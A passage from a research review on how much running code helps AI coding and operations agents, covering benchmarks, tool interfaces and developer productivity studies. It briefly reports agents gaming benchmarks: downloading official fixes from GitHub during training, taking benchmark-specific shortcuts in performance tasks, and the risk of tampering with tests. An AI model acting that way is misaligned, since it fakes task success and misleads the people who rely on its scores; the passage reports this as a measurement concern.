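The lower ends aren't controlled comparisons either. The Nebius run of Qwen3-Coder-480B with 100 turns is probably the closest match, since it used the same harness and turn limit. Using its score cuts the gap from 10.2 points to 5.3. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap stays above ten points whichever score one uses.

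SWE-Hero-32B provides the cleanest comparison, because nobody else had published scores for it that the researchers could have copied. Execution had even less effect on the Multilingual scores of its two smaller versions. The 7B model (7 billion parameters) resolved 29.2% of tasks with execution and 27.9% without, while the 14B model did slightly better without it, at 38.4% versus 37.5%.

### Why the two studies disagree

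Chance alone can't explain the original ten-point gaps. In 200 pairs of attempts on Verified, Claude Code and Codex together solved 12 tasks only with execution and 7 only without it, a gap of 2.5 points. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to 6.8. This excludes ten points but includes the 4.5 points for SWE-Hero-32B and the smallest recalculated gaps for MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, so much of the disagreement may come from the borrowed scores.

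A reasonable estimate from these studies is that running the project adds zero to seven points on Verified for a capable agent that can already search and edit files. This applies to models released by early 2026, and some clearly lose more than seven points without execution.

Training is the best-supported reason for the differences between models. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on tasks with working environments, and during reinforcement learning on software tasks the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. A model trained this way may have learned to depend on feedback, and may work badly when it is suddenly unavailable. Qwen3-Coder-480B had trouble adjusting. It kept trying to run code when Ludwig and colleagues used it to generate execution-free training examples, and they warn that such attempts can end in endless loops. SWE-Hero-32B, by contrast, had learned from 300,000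 recorded runs without execution and 13,000 with it, and the gap between its results with and without execution was small. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure how the gap changed during training. The model they started from solved only 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, too little for a gap to show.

The commercial models may also work out some of what a test would show through reasoning, without running the code. GPT-5.2 was used at a very high reasoning setting, and reasoning models are better at catching their own mistakes. But neither study varied the amount of reasoning, so this is conjecture.

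The two studies also restricted the agents differently. Lin and colleagues left a basic Python interpreter in place, so an agent could have tried out a short function in isolation, whereas Ludwig and colleagues banned Python entirely. Codex started almost no test runs under the ban and still did about as well as before, which shows that it could manage without the project's tests. But the counts cover only test commands, so Codex may still have used the interpreter, and the interpreter's effect is unknown.

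The prompts also differed. Lin and colleagues added two sentences about not running tests, while Ludwig and colleagues rewrote the whole workflow and removed the steps for creating tests and verifying the fix. Wording alone probably doesn't produce a ten-point gap, since changing the instructions about test writing moved the resolve rate by at most 2.6 points in experiments by Chen, Peng and colleagues. However, those experiments used different models, and the agents could still run code.

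**The choice of tasks** might have affected the gap, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Lin and colleagues used the first 100 tasks on each list, not a random sample. SWE-bench task names begin with the project's name, so if the lists are alphabetical, projects early in the alphabet will be over-represented. Scoring the NVIDIA runs on the same 100 Verified tasks would show whether this made a difference.

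Memorised solutions could make execution look less valuable than it is, since a model that remembers the official fix has little need to test it. Lin and colleagues compared the changes each agent submitted with and without execution. The two versions were identical on 24% of tasks for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, which suggests that the agents were not mostly reciting fixes word for word, though they could still have remembered roughly what a fix did. The researchers add that OpenCode's model finished training before Verified existed, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Verified is a selection of older bug reports whose fixes were already public.

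Memorisation does not obviously explain why the studies disagree, since both used Verified. If remembered Python fixes were hiding the value of execution, the gap should be larger on the multilingual tasks. It is larger for MiniMax-M2.5, but nearly the same for the two Qwen models and smaller for SWE-Hero-32B.

Execution can also inflate a score by letting the agent look up the answer. The Qwen Team found that agents learned during training to download the official fix from GitHub, even after the team had removed obvious traces of it from the project's history. The team then blocked commands that combined a link to the project with a download tool. There is no evidence that downloaded fixes affected the scores in the NVIDIA table, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with scores from runs whose network rules are unknown.

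### Do agents benefit from writing more tests?

Agents often write new tests as they work, though some models do so far more than others. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran six models on SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files on 83.6% of tasks and resolved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

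Differences between models can't show whether the tests help, so the researchers also changed the prompts. They asked two models to write at least one new test file per task and told two others not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks resolved before | Tasks resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
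| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks resolved was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2, the extra tests seem to have been wasted effort. The results for Kimi and DeepSeek are less clear. Both solved slightly fewer tasks, and the interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Some users might accept a small loss in exchange for halving the input tokens. The comparison is also imperfect because the "before" runs came from a public leaderboard, and some used a slightly different version of the harness.

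Agents that were told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests or try short commands. The experiment therefore measures the value of writing new test files and gives little evidence of how agents would perform if they couldn't run code.

Claude Opus 4.5 often used the files to look at what the program did, and many of them were not tests in the usual sense. The files it wrote for a solved task contained, on average, about 20 statements that printed a value and five that checked one. Printing values may be a sensible use of execution, since a printed value cannot wrongly reject a correct fix, but the model has to detect wrong values itself.

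Across 19 agents, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that those that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to resolve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.50. This is weak evidence that validation causes success, because better models may also validate more. Trae with the model Doubao spent only 0.1% of its steps on validation and still resolved 78.5% of tasks, almost as many as the best agent, which spent 39.3%.

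Extra testing tools can also cost more than they are worth. In one experiment, agents built the same web application 90 times from one specification. Giving them a browser-based testing tool raised costs by 42% to 68% without improving the functional score or reliability. The strongest models already scored close to full marks, so there were few faults left to find. The most common fault was in deployment, where the packaged application failed on the first try in 44% of runs. Money was better spent on a higher reasoning effort setting, which raised the share of runs that were perfect on the first try from 28% to 89% and increased costs by 9% to 29%.

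## Which coding work depends most on execution, and does the form of the tool matter?

Running the project adds little on most bug-fixing benchmarks, because a capable agent can often find the fix by reading the code. Other coding work needs facts that you can only get by running the code, such as how long a function takes. Sometimes the product, such as a trained model, doesn't exist until someone runs the code.

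### Work that reading can't finish

Suppose the online shop's order import works but takes four minutes. Nearly all that time goes to the date parser, which the program calls three million times. Someone reading the code might instead suspect a nested loop over the shipping zones, but that loop takes only milliseconds because the shop has six zones. A profiler, which records how long each function runs, would identify the parser immediately. Without one, the model can only estimate how much data passes through each line, and it can't measure whether its change made the import faster.

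*SWE-fficiency* (2025) is a benchmark of 498 such tasks from nine data-science and scientific-computing projects, including NumPy and pandas. The agent gets the complete project and a slow workload, and must speed up the workload without breaking the project's tests. The target is the speed-up that a human expert achieved. *PerfAgent* (2026) writes this kind of score as a ratio:

speed-up ratio = agent's speed-up / expert's speed-up

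If the expert cut a 12-second job to 3 seconds (four times as fast) and the agent cut it to 6 (twice as fast), the ratio of the agent's speedup to the expert's is 0.5. An agent that changed nothing would still get 0.25 on this job, so a low ratio can mean almost no progress. In November 2025 the tested agents averaged less than 0.23. They had trouble finding what to optimise, reasoning about execution across functions and keeping the code correct. Current models may do much better.

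A measured speed-up can also mislead. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) gives agents correct but deliberately slow programs, then applies hidden tests, verifies the speed-up and audits the record of the agent's actions. Some of the largest gains came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark, much like the key-value store that regenerated its data instead of storing it.

*SWE-Opt* (2026) and *SWE-Perf* (2025) come close to comparing optimisation with and without execution. Both test models that write a single patch from supplied files and agents that explore the project over many steps. But in one version of the single-patch test, the model receives the files that the reference solution changed. This removes much of the search for the slow code, so the comparison can't isolate the value of execution.

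It is difficult to set up an environment just by reading a project's files because they don't describe the whole machine. A package may need a missing system library, or installing it may break another package, and each error tends to appear only after the agent has fixed the one before. Data analysis has a similar problem. A shop's sales file may list some prices in pounds and others in pence, which a model can't detect without opening the file.

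A text-only model can write a training script, but the user wants the trained weights, which may take hours of computation to produce. The script may also need changes during training, for example if the error on the training data stops falling.

Terminal-Bench tests many of these kinds of work. Each task has a written instruction, a container to work in, tests that check the result and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The 89 tasks in version 2.0 included compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Version 3.0 checks products such as database snapshots, trained models, virtual-machine images and compiled programs. The harness copies these to a separate container before checking them, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

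Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists scores of 87.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.3% for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, which leaves little room for improvement. The 74 tasks in version 3.0 are much harder, and the best score at its release was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. For version 4.0, eight tasks were removed, 19 were fixed, and the time limit was set at eight hours per task, so its scores are not comparable with those from version 3.0.

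The same team helped build Terminal-Bench-Science, whose first release has 70 workflows drawn from researchers' own work. The best agent at release, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 30.0% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex completed 22.4%.

None of these scores measures how much execution adds. A text-only model would fail any task that asks for a trained model, however good its script was. A fairer baseline would let the model write one script and have the harness run it once, as PAL did for arithmetic. The tasks may also not represent ordinary work well, since *TerminalWorld* (2026) warns that tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers routinely do.

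### Scores with and without tools

AI companies publish scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The questions are not coding tasks, but the scores show how much tools help current models. The table combines company figures collected by R&D World (2026), Vellum and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points |
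|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

The gap reflects more than execution, since "tools" here often includes web search. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's test of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists web search, web page retrieval and code execution as the tools. With tools, the model could also use up to 3 million tokens, and the harness condensed its context every 50,000. Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a page, but the model could still look up the underlying facts. Search probably helps more than a code interpreter on questions about obscure facts.

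Tools add less for the models that do best without them, partly because those models have fewer wrong answers to correct. But the gain is also a smaller share of those wrong answers. It equals about 30% of the questions DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed without tools, and about 10% of those Fable 5.1 missed. The companies may have used different tools and limits, so the comparison between Claude models is more reliable than the comparison across companies.

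### Three interfaces for the same agent

Companies can provide execution in several forms. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, compared three:

- **Default tools:** the agent's usual tools, including a shell and dedicated tools for editing files.
- **Shell only:** a shell and tools for reading and searching files, but no editing tools.
- **Code only:** a single tool that runs Python or shell commands in a session that stays open.

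The agent could run code in all three interfaces, so the experiment measures the effect of the interface, not of execution itself. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks, such as data processing and machine learning, and 100 SWE-bench bug reports. Each agent attempted each task three times per interface, for about 3,500 runs in total. To prevent cheating, the researchers deleted each project's history, which might have contained the fix, and added the hidden tests only after the agent had finished.

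The next table compares the code-only interface with the cheaper of the other two, which was the shell-only interface for computation tasks and the default tools for bug fixing.

| Tasks | Agent | Difference in pass rate (points) | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Bug fixing | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
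| Bug fixing | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate was significant. With about 100 tasks per row, a difference of a few points is still possible, but the outcome rarely depended on the interface. All nine of an agent's attempts had the same result on 74% to 95% of tasks.

Costs varied more. Codex saved money on bug fixing by **batching** operations. On one bug in the documentation program Sphinx, it used three separate calls to look up information with the default tools, but put the same three lookups in one script with the code-only tool. On average, it made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9. (The paper's introduction suggests that each model request produced more tool calls in the code-only condition, but these counts show fewer.)

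Codex used 25% fewer input tokens with the code-only tool because the model had less to read at each step. The number of requests to the model stayed at about 18 per run. A script can trim its output before returning it, and the 99th percentile of result length fell from 40,000 characters by default to about 17,000.

Removing tools was not enough to produce this saving. Codex cost 4.8% more on bug fixing with only the shell than with its default tools.

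Claude Code didn't batch its operations on these bugs, and editing files also took more work. Its default tools can replace a passage of text with one call, but with the code-only tool it had to write a script for each edit. It produced 40% more output tokens on bug fixing, and the increase tended to be larger on tasks where it wrote more editing text. This fits the overall pattern, since an agent that writes a new program for a computation task has little existing code to edit.

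Expensive failures may explain the rest of Claude Code's extra cost. The code-only tool cost 14.4% more across all 100 bugs, but only 4.1% more on the 49 that Claude Code usually solved with every interface. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that most of the extra cost came from long attempts at bugs the agent couldn't solve. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because neither cost difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for editing friction is better, because output tokens were still 44% higher on the 49 bugs, a statistically significant difference.

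The Codex results also depend on the agent having followed instructions. Codex has no setting to disable its editing tool, so the researchers told the agent in the prompt not to use the tool. An audit of one round of bug-fixing runs found four uses in the code-only condition, compared with 344 by default, but the audit couldn't detect every equivalent way of editing a file.

### The shrinking advantage of special interfaces

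The interface seemed to matter much more in 2024. Yang and colleagues reported that SWE-agent's purpose-built interface beat a plain shell by 10.7 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite when both used GPT-4 Turbo.

This figure appears to be the difference between SWE-agent's 18.0% and the plain shell's 7.3%, but it combines the effect of the interface with that of a worked demonstration that only SWE-agent had in its prompt. When the shell agent also had a demonstration, it resolved 11.0%, a gap of 7.0 points. The gap was 9.0 points (16.3% to 7.3%) when neither agent had one. The interface still made a substantial difference in both comparisons.

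Editing was the main problem with a plain shell. GPT-4 Turbo had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line changes, and neither method showed it the result. SWE-agent's editor could replace a range of lines in one command, display the new text, and reject changes that introduced syntax errors. Without the editor, SWE-agent's score fell to 10.3%, close to the shell agent's. With the editor but without the syntax check, it was 15.0%.

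Extra tools could also make the agent worse. When a search tool showed matches one at a time, the model tended to go through all of them and use up its budget. It resolved 12.0% of the bugs with this tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

Later models did well with much simpler interfaces. According to SWE-bench, mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of Python, scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified using only a shell in July 2025. Yang, Yu and Desell put its later scores above 74%. The SWE-bench team now shows Verified results from this agent by default. The team explains on its Bash Only page that a shared, minimal harness makes it easier to compare the models themselves.

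Results from Terminal-Bench 2.1 also suggest that special tools now add little. The first two columns of scores below come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and the last shows Anthropic's results as reported in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

| Model | Model developer's own agent | Terminus 2 | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% | about 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | 84.3% |
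| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | not listed | 82.7% |

Terminus 2 is also a simple harness, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes as a loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal. The companies' own agents beat it by 5.2 points with GPT-5.5 and 2.7 points with Fable 5. But the shell-only mini-SWE-agent did slightly better than Claude Code with both Claude models. The leaderboard's margins of error are about two points either way, and Anthropic may have used different settings, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one harness is better than another.

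The most likely reason for the change since 2024 is that models have become better at using a shell and recovering from failed edits. These results don't prove it, because the harnesses and tasks changed too. Researchers would have to run old and new models with the same set of interfaces to separate the causes. The advantage of code over JSON in the CodeAct experiments also dates from around 2024 and may have shrunk since.

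### When the interface still matters

The form of the tool matters more when it changes what the agent can access. *MCPWorld* (2025) tested agents on desktop applications with and without a shell. For agents that otherwise had only a fixed set of functions for each application, the shell raised task completion from 43.0% to 53.2%. On the hardest tasks, it rose from 26.7% to 40.0%, in part because the agents could use the shell to get around missing functions. Agents that could already control the screen improved only from 67.0% to 70.7% overall.

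An agent needs screen control as well as a shell when part of its task is on the screen. *WeaveBench* (2026) built its tasks to require both a command line and screen control. No model completed more than 3.5% with the command line alone or 1.8% with the screen alone, and access to both raised the pass rate by 31.6 points. The size of this gap reflects the choice of tasks.

Performance optimisation may be another exception. *PERFOPT-Bench* found that moving a model to a different agent framework could substantially change its speed-ups on individual tasks, although no combination of model and framework was best on every task. Frameworks differ in their prompts and stopping rules as well as their tools, so this doesn't show which difference mattered.

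## Do developers get more done with agents that run code?

Most benchmarks don't measure how much work an agent saves a developer by running code itself. A company could measure this directly by giving its developers the same model and file access for every task, but letting the agent run code on only a randomly chosen half of them. No one seems to have published such a trial. Existing studies compare agents with older assistants, or AI with no AI, so the ability to run code is only one of several differences between the groups.

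### A suggestion tool and an agent compared

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Twenty students did one programming task with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions inside the editor, and another of the same type with the coding agent OpenHands. They used the tools in random order and had 40 minutes with each. All of them already used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent. The tasks were to fix bugs, add features to the plotting library Matplotlib, or collect and analyse data from the web. The researchers chose bugs and data problems that OpenHands had failed to solve by itself.

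Participants got 60% of the tasks right with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot, which works out at 12 people and 5. Those who succeeded spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands, compared with 25.1 with Copilot. But the 12.5 minutes leave out the time when the agent was working. With that included, the average was 27.9 minutes, so people did not finish sooner. They had less to do while they waited, which helps only if they have something else to get on with. (One participant complained of "just kind of sitting there".)

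Recordings and logs show that OpenHands took over installing packages and running the code. With Copilot, participants did both themselves, and one needed about eight minutes just to get the project working. With OpenHands, they hardly mentioned installation and typically asked the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed.

The 35-point gap almost certainly overstates the effect of execution. OpenHands could also browse the web, and nobody using Copilot completed either of the data problems, which required collecting data from websites. Participants chose their own model in Copilot, while OpenHands always used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Copilot wasn't a text-only tool either, since it could edit files with the user's approval and had a mode that proposed terminal commands. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

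Despite these results, a small majority of participants said they understood Copilot's output better, and on balance the group preferred to keep using Copilot.

### Output after people adopt agents

Agents that run code have to improve on the gains developers already get from assistants that only suggest it. MIT Sloan describes field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer in which an early coding assistant made developers more productive. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a gain of roughly 26% from those experiments.

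Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, before and after its agent became the default mode. After the change, the companies merged 39% more pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for colleagues to check and merge), relative to the trend at organisations that did not use Cursor. *The productivity impact of coding agents* reports that the average number of lines and files per merged request did not change significantly, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Schulz, who wrote it, is Cursor's president, so this is a vendor's summary of an outside researcher's work.

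These companies already had the editor, so they were switching from one way of using AI to another, which makes the study more relevant to execution than a comparison with no AI. But the comparison group was small. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports 24 organisations with Cursor and eight without. The 39% would also include the effect of any better model that reached Cursor's users during the same months.

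Two larger studies cover both suggestion tools and agents. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and matched each person who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares companies that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from 718 firms. In the table, a commit is a saved set of changes, and finished work means software releases for the GitHub users and completed tasks or projects for the firms.

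| Measure | GitHub users, autocomplete | GitHub users, interactive agents | Firms, assistants | Firms, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +5% | +23% |
| Finished work | +10% | +20% | no significant change | no significant change |

Agents have larger effects than suggestion tools on every measure of code written. The effects for firms are much smaller, probably because Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that adopts a tool, including people who rarely open it. For assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

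Developers may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to do a lot of coding, which would make any tool look good. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro had no lasting rise in commits, while those who started using Docker, which packages software into containers, had a 23% rise. Even if timing explained all of that 23%, most of the 109% rise for agents would remain.

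### METR's trials

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got a much less favourable result from a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that nearly all the developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and that 44% had never used Cursor before.

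Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include no change, so neither group clearly worked faster with AI.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. These choices excluded the developers and tasks that AI would help most, so METR thinks the real time saving is probably larger.

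Agents also made time hard to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and the hours they reported for a task no longer matched the effort it took. The same problem affects the difference between 12.5 and 27.9 minutes in the user study.

METR's trials compare AI with no AI, and the developers could use chat, suggestions and agents as they liked. Neither the 19% slowdown in early 2025 nor a later saving of 18% would therefore show whether execution itself helped.

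### From trying code out to reviewing it

In the 2025 trial, developers using AI spent less time on coding, research and testing. But The Pragmatic Engineer reports that they spent more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output, and that this extra time exceeded the time saved.

In a company, colleagues do much of the extra reviewing. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms' developers wrote 30% more code, but the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update to Chen and Stratton's paper, with data up to August 2026, that still suggests review is the constraint.

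Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking and integrating. Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. Suppose that AI multiplies the code arriving at a stage by A and that human effort stays the same. The output of the stage then grows by a factor of

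[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ measures how much the stage depends on incoming code: at the starting point, 1% more code raises output by θ%. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code gives 21% more output, and an unlimited amount of code gives only 26% more. Developers can also move time from writing to reviewing, which this formula leaves out, so the real ceiling is probably higher.

Using AI to review code has not obviously reduced the pressure on reviewers. Researchers with Microsoft affiliations surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI review liked it but had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't, according to *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-generated article. The survey can't show that AI review fails, since the teams with the longest queues may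 be the keenest to try it. It does suggest that the queues are partly caused by developers submitting code they have not read.

The evidence on defects is mixed. According to Schulz, Sarkar's study found that companies did not undo merged changes significantly more often, and that the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, reports a short-lived gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity and in warnings from automatic checkers. These results can both be true, because teams tend to undo a change when something visibly breaks, while complicated code may work for years and slow developers down only when they have to modify it.

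### Better models or better tools?

Agents now complete far more whole projects than they did a year ago. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real paid freelance projects, many of them outside software, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

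Both the models and their tools improved over those 13 months, so the rise can't be credited to either alone. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% in the same results, so if Anthropic gave both models the same tools, the choice of model alone made a difference of about 20 points. Ordinary office work may also be harder than the index suggests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

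Better models seem to explain part of the gains in the workplace studies too. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on commits among early adopters of Claude Code levelled off during the months of Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants a model to use while trying to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

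In June 2026, a US export-control order cut developers off from Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard found that the switch barely changed how much work they merged, and that adopting an agent at all mattered far more than which model it used, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), another AI-generated summary. This result may differ from METR's because the two studies counted different things. In METR's pilot, a faster script counted immediately, but a pull request has to wait for a reviewer whichever model wrote it.

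If Hua is right, the tool matters a lot, but developers who adopt an agent get file search and multi-file editing along with execution. None of the workplace studies has a group whose agent could read and edit files but not run anything, so they can't show how much execution contributes. Demirer and colleagues did not analyse chatbots separately, because people use them on many platforms and for many things besides coding, so even their data can't show how an agent compares with pasting code from a chat window.

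The user study by Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues is still the best direct evidence for execution, because participants gave the agent tasks that require running commands, such as installing packages and running and debugging code. It is unknown how much of the 12.6 minutes saved came from the agent's ability to run commands. A study using METR's pilot design could measure this if every participant had the same model and only some of the agents could execute code.

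## Why do operations agents need to query running systems?

Operations work means keeping a computer system available to its users. An on-call engineer gets an automatic alert, decides whether anything is wrong, finds the cause (diagnosis) and gets the service working again (mitigation). The alert may be a single line, so the engineer has to get most of the facts from the system itself.

Many incidents start with a change to the system itself. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of severe incidents.

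### A checkout that fails after a release

In another invented example, the online shop releases a new version of its checkout at 11:40. At 12:05 the on-call engineer gets an alert that 17% of checkouts are failing.

A text-only model given the alert and a note about the release might sensibly suggest undoing the release and list other possible causes, such as an outage at the payment provider, an expired security certificate or a shortage of database connections. The right cause may well be on the list, but the model can't determine which one it is.

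An agent with read-only access can make four queries, each to a different kind of data.

| Kind of data | What the agent finds | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics (numbers recorded at regular intervals) | Failures began at 12:02, as lunchtime traffic doubled from 1.5 to 3 checkouts per second | The fault depends on load, which would explain the delay after the release |
| Traces (the path of a request through the shop's services) | Failed checkouts wait ten seconds for a database connection and never reach the payment provider | The payment provider is not the cause |
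| Logs (messages that programs write as they run) | "Connection pool full, 5 of 5 in use" | The checkout has run out of connections |
| Configuration (the settings a program runs with) | The release cut the limit from 20 connections to 5 | The release caused the shortage |

The agent can check this explanation with arithmetic. If each checkout holds a connection for two seconds, five connections can serve 5 / 2 = 2.5 checkouts per second. When 3 arrive per second, 0.5 of every 3 must fail, which matches the 17% in the alert. The old limit allowed 10 checkouts per second.

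The shop's tests had passed because they placed one order at a time. Tian and colleagues designed their benchmark so that every faulty code change also passes the service's unit tests before it reaches the running system.

The text-only model's first suggestion, undoing the release, would have worked here. It would not have helped if the payment provider had been down, and it could have made things worse if the release had also changed the database structure.

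### How far text alone goes

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of advice on 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed any sentences that gave away the answer, then asked eight models to name the cause and the repair from the title and a short summary. In one report, Gmail delivered messages late around the world for about an hour. Engineers reversed a configuration change that had affected how Gmail managed traffic and caused the delay, but a description of late email contains no hint of that change.

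The models' answers shared little wording with the engineers' accounts. On BLEU-4, which scores overlap in sequences of up to four words from 0 to 100, the best average for root causes on any of the five sources was 3.08. The suggested repairs tended to be generic.

But these scores are a poor guide to how often the models were wrong. A correct diagnosis worded differently from the reference answer gets a low BLEU-4 score, and the study's measure of similar meaning gave strong and weak models similar scores (82.0 for GPT-4.1 and 78.9 for the weakest model on the Google Workspace reports). Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can score well and still name the wrong cause.

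In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared three GPT-4 systems on incidents at Microsoft and checked the answers by hand. Two systems answered from ten similar past incidents, one directly and one after reasoning step by step. The third was an agent that could search past incidents and reread the incident report. None could query the affected system.

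Direct answering and step-by-step reasoning each got 38 of 97 answers right, while the agent, which searched old reports, got 34. But only 4 of the agent's answers contained invented facts, compared with 39 for direct answering and 12 for step-by-step reasoning. In 39 cases, the agent responded that it lacked the evidence to name a cause.

The same researchers then spent four weeks with an Azure team and gave the agent access to the team's databases and troubleshooting guides. One type of alert reported that a cluster of machines had drifted from its central settings. If the cluster had no customers, this was a false alarm; otherwise, someone had to start a repair job. The alert had no description, so a model could not have told from the text which case applied.

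The agent took a sample query from the guide, adapted it, used error messages to correct its mistakes, and consistently recognised the false alarms. It was less reliable when the cluster did have customers, because it had to filter the results. On incidents that needed several guides, it completed only one or two diagnostic steps before it reached its limit of 20 turns. Roy and colleagues give no success rates for this part of the study, so their results show that an agent can use queries to answer a question the report leaves open, but not how often it succeeds.

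### Which benefits carry over from coding?

Execution helps a coding agent find missing facts, check its answers, compute results and complete the work. Finding facts matters more in operations, because project files don't contain facts such as the number of database connections in use at 12:05.

Computing also matters more in operations. Engineers call metrics, traces and logs **telemetry**. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) extracted about 2 gigabytes of it for each half-hour failure in one benchmark. A model can't read that much, so someone has to select part of it in advance or a program has to search it.

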